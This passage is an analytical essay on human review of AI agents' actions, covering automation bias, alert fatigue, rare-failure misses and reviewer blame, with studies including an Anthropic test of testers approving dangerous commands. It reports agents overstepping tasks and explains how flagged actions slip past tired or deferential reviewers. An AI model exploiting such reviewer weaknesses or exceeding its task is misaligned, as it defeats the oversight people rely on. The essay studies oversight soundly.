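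If the reviewer can't read the evidence, the request should go to someone who can. At the furniture shop this would have meant waiting until morning, and the delay would have done little harm. If an expert could find the problem but would need more than ten minutes, reviewers need more time for each request, which requires either more reviewers or fewer requests.

None of this helps much when trained people have time to read a line and still overlook it, so the task itself has to change. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught one hidden fault 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, so success can depend on what people have to find. How they looked seems to matter too, since they repaired the fault in 26 of the 40 attempts in which they tested a specific risk in the task's requirements, but in only two of the other 31. The shop could therefore require its reviewer to find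 out which programs use a column before she approves its deletion, instead of asking her whether the request looks all right. It could also have the software refuse to delete any column that a program has read in the past month, so that nobody has to notice the line.

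## Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on software's output instead of looking at the evidence. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of bias in hiring software).

The definition covers two errors. People make a commission error when they follow a system's wrong advice, and an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the system didn't point it out. At the furniture shop, the reviewer would make a commission error if the screen rated the column deletion "low risk" and she approved it despite a line showing that the refunds program used the column. An auditor would make an omission error if they skipped the same deletion in the weekly log because the monitor had not flagged it.

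Some of the early evidence came from flight simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 students in a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who had only their instruments. The report *Automation* compared people's performance on the same events with and without a decision aid, and attributed the omission errors to having the aid. But it also found that people with the aid did slightly better on the events where the aid worked properly.

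*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how software that warns of dangerous prescriptions affects prescribing errors. The software reduced errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it gave no alert for a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. They also acted on false alerts.

### Reasonable reliance, anchoring and inattention

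Relying on software that is sometimes wrong can still be sensible. Suppose the prescribing software is wrong in a share $w$ of cases, and that both percentages compare with prescribing unaided. Then the number of errors, as a multiple of the unaided number, is

$$0.412(1-w)+1.866w,$$

which is less than 1 as long as $w$ is below about 0.40. So even software that was wrong in a third of cases would prevent more errors than it caused. (This counts all errors as equally serious and assumes that people would rely on the software just as much if it were wrong more or less often, which is doubtful.)

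A doctor can be reasonable to follow such software even though she will sometimes make a mistake that she would have avoided alone. She shows automation bias if she lets the software's output replace other evidence that she had or could easily have checked. Reasonable reliance and bias can look the same from the outside, because in both cases the doctor followed the advice. A reviewer's job is to catch the cases that the software gets wrong, so a habit of going along with it may give good results on average and still defeat the purpose of having a reviewer.

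Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgments close to a starting figure or first opinion. It doesn't require a machine, or any belief that the source is competent. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* counted anchoring and automation bias separately among six breast radiologists. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's suggestion wrong, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases and anchoring in 33.9%, so a study that doesn't separate them may well be measuring both.

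Automation bias also differs from inattention, which makes a reviewer miss things whatever the software shows. Automation bias depends on the software's output, and a reviewer who has it can look at contrary evidence and still explain it away or fail to take it in.

### Wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

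| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they overstate the harm that wrong suggestions did. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap also includes the help from right ones. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the AI was simulated and made errors far more often than systems in clinical use. In Sánchez's view, the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much this matters in routine screening.

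Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a cleaner comparison, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's own recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

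The physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The raw difference was 11.6 percentage points, and the statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six cases and the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, the raw drop on those three was about 23 points.

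So training did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez points out. The trial also compared good AI advice with partly bad AI advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when an accurate system becomes inaccurate. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made it correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

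Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected its answer 58% of the time. They did not follow it blindly, but a participant who ignored the AI would probably have done better. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

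In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake. The AI was right 90% of the time, and they would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. They may have had trouble telling good advice from bad, which is a somewhat different problem from excessive trust. The malfunction was also unusually severe, since a real system is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the pictures of the heart sounds didn't match the audio, so the AI's answers weren't the only thing that had changed.

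### Missing alerts

These three experiments gave people advice on every case. But a monitor often gives no signal, and people may take this to mean that all is well. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this effect in ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas.

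In 14 of the cases, the tool missed a cancer. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at slightly fewer spots per second in these cases when they had the tool, 0.44 compared with 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in detection, so less looking may not explain all of it.

The tool also raised false alarms in 14 healthy cases. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it, perhaps because a mark on the image gave them something to check and dismiss. Less experienced readers may not manage this. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms cut the share of healthy brain scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, but made no difference to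 very experienced readers.

The study had only ten readers, and the tool missed cancers in nearly a quarter of the cases, far more often than it would in ordinary screening. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the readers had little experience of using AI. A much larger Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reviewed by Sánchez, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 5.0 with standard reading by two people. AI can therefore make people miss some cancers and still raise the total they find.

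Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety without considering how often the system misses things. They argue that the resulting harm is hard to trace. When someone accepts bad advice, the advice is on record, but when a missing alert leads a doctor to overlook a disease, the record shows only the doctor's oversight. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, omission errors are especially likely to make a scapegoat of the human reviewer, because an investigator would see no sign that the software had contributed.

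### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Wrong information from any source might mislead people just as much, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name. The simulator research doesn't rule this out. *Automation* describes the bias as unique to automated settings, but it only compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. A human assistant who missed the same events might have caused the same errors.

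In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had 265 physicians in the United States and Canada each diagnose eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice sharply lowered diagnostic accuracy, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as much.

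The physicians varied a lot. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% got both cases wrong. Each radiologist saw only two such cases, so some of this variation is luck, but it suggests that a deployer shouldn't judge all its reviewers by the average.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that it can matter whether reviewers are told a judgement came from a person or an algorithm. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithm. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

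When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were further below the fair grade if they thought an algorithm had proposed it than if they thought a colleague had. The gap was about 1.6 points under the algorithm label and 1.4 under the human label. The adjusted difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

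Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw the harsh algorithm as more competent. I find this hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated human graders' ability higher in both situations.

The label's effect was also small compared with that of the proposed grade itself. The proposed grade of 5 was 3 points off, and on average teachers corrected only about half of that error, even when they thought a colleague had made it.

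People can also be more sceptical of a machine. In breast screening, a second reader often checks the first reader's opinion, which is closer to a reviewer's job than making a diagnosis is. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI as if it came from a person. (Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, which raised more false alarms.)

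This research provides strong evidence that wrong suggestions sway people, but not that they sway people more when they come from a machine. This makes little difference to the first premise of the scapegoating argument, because a reviewer who sees a wrong judgment before forming her own is less likely to catch the failure, whether the judgment came from software or a colleague.

### From diagnoses to flagged actions

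None of these experiments involved an AI agent's actions, so we can only infer what they imply for reviewers. Most participants received advice about a case, whereas the evening-shift reviewer receives an alarm about an action and the agent's summary of it. Which way bias would push her depends on what is on her screen.

If the reviewer sees only the flag and the command, deferring to the monitor means stopping the action. The resulting errors would mostly be refusals of harmless actions, which delay work but don't allow harm. There is some reason to expect this, because teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study accepted harsh judgments from an algorithm more readily. But experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study got better at dismissing false alarms, which casts doubt on it.

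When the agent's explanation appears beside the flag, the reviewer sees two conflicting automated outputs. The flag suggests that the action is risky, while the explanation gives a specific reason to think it is fine, such as that the column is unused. In many cases the reviewer would probably follow the explanation, because a reason is easier to act on than a score and approving the request clears it from the queue. Automation bias would then make approval more likely, and the monitor's correct warning would have little effect.

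Some requests reach a reviewer because of a fixed rule, such as one requiring a person to approve every deletion. If the monitor gives such a request a low risk score, the score works like the wrong advice in the medical experiments, and automation bias again pushes the reviewer towards approval.

An auditor who looks through unflagged actions is like a screening reader whose tool has marked nothing. The absence of a flag is evidence that an action is harmless. On the furniture shop's figures, about one unflagged action in 6,000 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so the auditor can reasonably spend less time on each unflagged action. But it would be bias to pass over a deletion whose log entry plainly shows that another program uses the data.

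By this standard, the evening-shift reviewer in the original story did not show automation bias, because nothing on her screen contradicted the agent's summary.

### Forming a view first

One proposed remedy is to make people record their own judgment before they see the software's. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing" technique. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such techniques reduced over-reliance on AI.

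Schlicker and colleagues tested the remedy in their heart-sound experiment, and it did not help. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

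The accuracy of the participants' first answers held steady across the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than that of their final answers. So they often abandoned correct answers. Deference explains this better than anchoring, because they gave their first answers before seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first answers also fell as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have responded to disagreements with the AI partly by doubting themselves.

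This is one laboratory study with 24 people in each group, and the claim of 96% accuracy gave participants a reason to trust the AI over their own ears. The study doesn't show that forming a view first is useless, but a deployer shouldn't assume that it works.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, and that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind. Warnings may help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received a warning reported noticing errors in an AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The European Union's AI Act also relies on awareness of automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still miss a particular error.

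To form a view first, a reviewer of agents would read the command and record what it would change before seeing the monitor's score or the agent's explanation. Unless the deployer mixed in some unflagged actions, she would still know that any request in her queue had raised concern. Karraz and Shahin object that such a step cannot help when no alert triggers it. Their objection applies to a procedure that starts with a flag, but not to one that covers every case, as Schlicker and colleagues' did. With 10,000 actions a day, the shop could apply such a procedure only to a sample.

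The heart-sound results also suggest a change to the procedure. Participants' first answers contained useful information, but participants could overwrite those answers. The shop's software could keep the reviewer's first judgment and send the request to a second person whenever she changes it from "stop" to "approve" after reading the agent's explanation. The second person should judge the command before learning what the agent or the first reviewer concluded.

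## Fatigue, volume and rare failures

Automation bias can mislead a reviewer on her first request of the day. Other problems build up as she works through a queue, and people tend to call all of them review fatigue. At least four mechanisms are worth separating:

- Attention falls during a long watch.
- People respond less to a request when they have seen many like it.
- People miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare.
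- People who only supervise a task lose the skill they need to judge it.

A break might restore a reviewer's attention, but it would not help when the reviewer misses harmful requests because they are rare or because the reviewer has forgotten a skill. An employer who blames every missed request on tiredness will often choose the wrong remedy.

### Long watches

Psychologists call the decline in attention over a period of monitoring the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, says it is well documented that people monitoring for a rare signal detect it less often as the signal becomes rarer and the monitoring goes on longer.

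This finding applies to some kinds of review more than others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that appear briefly, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. Someone supervising the furniture shop's agents live, with seconds to object to each command, is in much the same position as the people in the experiments. The evening-shift reviewer is closer to the radiologist, because each request waits ten minutes for her. She can still get tired, but if her mind wanders for thirty seconds, she has time to read the command again.

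### Repeated requests

Much of the evidence on repeated warnings comes from medicine, where clinicians "accept" an alert when they follow its recommendation. A low acceptance rate there corresponds to a high approval rate for flagged AI actions, because both mean that people are overriding the warnings.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. One is overload, where clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where each alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug warnings over three and a half years.

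Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, so on this model a clinician who averages five per visit would accept reminders about half as often as one who averages three. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was associated with a 10% lower likelihood. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

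These results fit overload better than desensitisation, though the evidence on desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compares clinicians with one another, and those clinicians may differ in ways the records don't show. It also counts accepted alerts rather than correct decisions, and many overrides are justified.

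Later work mostly supports the view that too many alerts do harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored or disabled the alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10, though the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. People may also misjudge whether they have alert fatigue. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because staff did not rely on them.

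If the same holds for agents, the number of requests in the evening-shift reviewer's queue matters less than how many of them give her no new information. If a monitor flagged every routine deletion, she would come to expect flagged deletions to be routine.

### Rare failures

In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe attributed it to people giving up each search sooner after a long run of pictures without a target.

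The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since calling back a healthy woman has consequences in a clinic but not in a test.

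Part of the effect is sensible inference. Suppose that a share $r$ of the requests in a reviewer's queue are harmful, and that she notices a clue that appears $L$ times as often in harmful requests as in harmless ones. The odds that the request is harmful are then

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\times L.$$

If $L$ is 9 and half the requests in a queue are harmful, the odds are 9 to 1, and the request is 90% likely to be harmful. In a queue where one request in a hundred is harmful, the same clue makes it only about 8% likely. A reviewer who stops requests that are probably harmful would stop this one in the first queue and approve it in the second, even though she was equally attentive in both.

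Whether 8% is low enough to approve depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a bad deletion does twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, she should stop any request that is more than about 5% likely to be harmful. Approving this one because it is "probably fine" would then be a mistake, because the job calls for a stricter standard.

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those on average. The researchers then took seven students' answers for each image and went with the majority, and the miss rate went up. If each of three people independently catches a bad item with probability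 $p$, the majority catches it with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p),$$

which is less than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. A rule that lets any one reviewer stop an action avoids this problem, but it stops more harmless actions too.

The prevalence effect depends on how common harm is among the items a person sees, so a monitor can reduce it by flagging actions for review. In the furniture shop's busier example, one in a thousand actions is harmful, but one in six flagged actions is. An auditor of unflagged actions would be much more exposed to the effect, because only about one in 6,000 of those actions is harmful.

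One kind of harm can be rare even in a queue with plenty of harmful requests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop's reviewer may get good at catching mass deletions and unapproved payments but still miss a harmful change to a column that a monthly program depends on, because such a request comes up once a year.

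The effect can be reversed, at least for a while. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport screeners were better at catching banned objects in a set of images that contained many of them, and that the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again.

### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic directly tested how well people review an agent's commands, and published the results in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

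The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often they disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a backup to the monitor, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it allowed. The left-hand column is more relevant to a design like the furniture shop's, where a person decides on whatever the monitor flags. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the monitor would have stopped. However, they saw no flags, and might have looked harder if they had.

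Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving from other work, not understood the command, or not cared.

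The decline is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's post does not say that the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Even if the decline is real, falling attention, habituation and a growing expectation that every request is safe would each produce it.

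The testers were not working on their own projects, so a ruined codebase would have cost them nothing. That probably made them less careful than an engineer would be at work, although knowing about the evaluation may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, namely making the monitor the default in place of most approval requests. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but the company chose the comparison, and clearly dangerous commands are what its monitor is for. The post doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the monitor refused in this study. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (In the company's earlier test on ordinary actions, the monitor wrongly stopped only 0.4%, so this one was probably not so crude.)

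The study is strong evidence that people who approve a stream of requests in somebody else's project will let through a command they should refuse. It is weaker evidence about careful review, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier post, Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with the monitor is "arguably a regression". That is consistent with the study if examining a few important changes is a different activity from clicking through fifty prompts, but the experiment didn't test that kind of examination. The evening-shift reviewer, who has twelve requests and ten minutes for each, is somewhere between the two.

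### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in real use as a sign that many users approve requests reflexively. It could equally mean that most requests are safe. If ten requests in a thousand are harmful, a user who refuses thirty has a 97% approval rate whether those thirty include all ten harmful requests or none.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users read some of what an agent presents to them. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, so how carefully they review explains only part of the contrast with permission requests.

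Anthropic's data on harm in real sessions is more informative. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the monitor decided. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The sample also excludes unflagged sessions.

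Practitioners' accounts support the idea that scrutiny declines. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Several interviewees said they had given up reading an agent's reasoning because it took too long or there was too much of it. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut back on or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

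These are self-reports from volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share of people who have become less careful is higher. But in the same survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Reading the risky requests and skimming the rest is a reasonable way to handle a long queue if the risky ones look risky. It fails for requests like the setup script that Zhong and colleagues describe, which looks routine but can do anything.

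Although many respondents skipped the reasoning already available to them, 57.9% wanted permanent records of what the agent did. These findings can be consistent, because a record is useful after something has gone wrong even if nobody read it before.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

One response to too many requests is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. In the study, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading their private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

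One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How participants decided | Participants | Average number of requests | Overstepping actions blocked |
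|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| On what the model passed on | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| By rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

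The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the overstepping actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the case-by-case group. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had personally approved 133. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

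Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so that group was not fully comparable with the others. The gap was similar among participants from the randomised phase, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

The results give some reason to doubt that volume is the main problem. Seven of the ten requests in the group with the model overstepped, compared with seven of eighteen in the case-by-case group. Having fewer requests and a higher share that overstepped should both have made overstepping easier to catch, yet the group with the model blocked no more of it. However, eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and participants in the case-by-case group spent only about eight seconds on each.

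The 59.6% is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the two figures measure different things. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, and the agent often overstepped, sometimes harmlessly. In the case-by-case group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Participants who approved the phone call had not necessarily missed anything, whereas nobody had a good reason to approve the commands in Anthropic's study.

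### Losing the skill to judge

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show a loss of skill. The classic account of that loss is a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, which Mitchell and colleagues take as their starting point. Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators practise the work less and follow it less closely as the automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

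At the furniture shop, the engineer responsible for the database would probably have known to ask what else used the column, because he has broken things by deleting columns before. If agents make all such changes for the next three years, he will still have the authority to approve them, but less of the experience. A new engineer might never gain that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people who rely on an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge, all of which oversight requires. As these abilities weaken, people turn to shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. The agent could then get worse too, because developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired people approve plans that are easy to skim, training may favour those plans over sound ones. Mitchell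 and colleagues present this loop as a risk and haven't measured it.

They raise the obvious objection themselves, that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. On this view, the cognitive effects are real but modest, and designing around them now would address a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while following a plan with many steps. Second, there are more and more reports of people struggling to keep their attention on agents, and a study found reduced brain connectivity in essay writers who used a language model. Third, agents are improving faster than people can adapt to them.

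The reply about search engines is the most persuasive, but it shows that overseeing agents is harder, not that people can't learn to do it. The brain measurements are weak evidence here because they were taken while people wrote essays with a language model, not while they oversaw agents, and lower connectivity need not mean worse judgment. Rapid improvement in agents could make oversight harder by making their errors subtler, but it could also make errors less frequent.

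The evidence also doesn't fully match the slogan. Most of the findings that Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who use AI to do their work, and their skill may erode because they delegate the work rather than because they oversee the AI. Salerno and colleagues, for example, cite a recent experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026) in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. An employee who reviews agents for part of the week and does database work for the rest might keep her skills.

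People adapt in some conditions. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught many more hidden faults after seeing how their first programs had turned out, and Claude Code's experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. But the study's participants improved after learning what they had missed, and most reviewers rarely find out. The evening-shift reviewer heard about the column after nine days because the refund run failed. If she approved something last month that caused less obvious damage, she has had no chance to learn from it.

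## Who is blamed when a reviewed system fails

The second premise of the argument is that people blame reviewers for the failures they miss. Without that blame, reviewers are not scapegoats, however many failures they miss. Experiments can test this premise by describing the same failure to many people and changing one detail, such as how much control the operator had, but nobody in an experiment loses a job or goes to court. People do in real cases, but few of those cases involve a person who reviews an AI agent's actions.

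### A nurse, an IT department and a hospital board

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports the experiments that come closest to testing whether reviewers are blamed for failures they cannot catch. Participants read about a hospital AI system that sorts incoming patients by urgency and misclassifies one, who dies as a result. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

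The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. In one version the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, in another the nurse stepped in only when necessary, and in the third the system ran without human control. Ratings for the nurse were very similar in the first two versions, and both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large gap. Apparently people care a lot about whether someone was overseeing the system, but very little about how they did it. If this also holds in the furniture shop, a supervisor who had seconds to object to a live command would be blamed about as much as a reviewer who had ten minutes.

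The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had set up human control, using a standard from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Under this standard, a system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the hospital's system failed this standard, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

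The nurse may well have taken more blame than their control warranted, since bad design presumably leaves an operator with less real control, and the blame did not fall to match. But the IT staff and the board, who had more control, got more blame when they had done a worse job. Participants did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be shared out, so any excess blame on the nurse would be unfair but not scapegoating, because it would not reduce the blame on anyone else.

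The extra blame for the people higher up was modest. The quality of the set-up explained roughly 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, but less than 0.1% for the nurse. With 520 participants, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one for the IT staff, so it probably didn't simply miss an effect for the nurse.

The participants' reasoning is less clear. The abstract gives neither the wording of the stories nor the average ratings, and some participants may not have realised that a badly designed system is harder for a nurse to correct. The stories also mentioned all four parties, whereas someone who hears about a real accident on the news may hear only about the operator and so be unable to blame the board.

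### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Two other experiments asked people to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the first, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists, one who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also looked at the images, what it had found, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed:

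| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. Compared with the version without AI, the radiologist was blamed nearly 19 percentage points more often when an AI had caught the bleed, and only about six points less often when the AI had missed it too.

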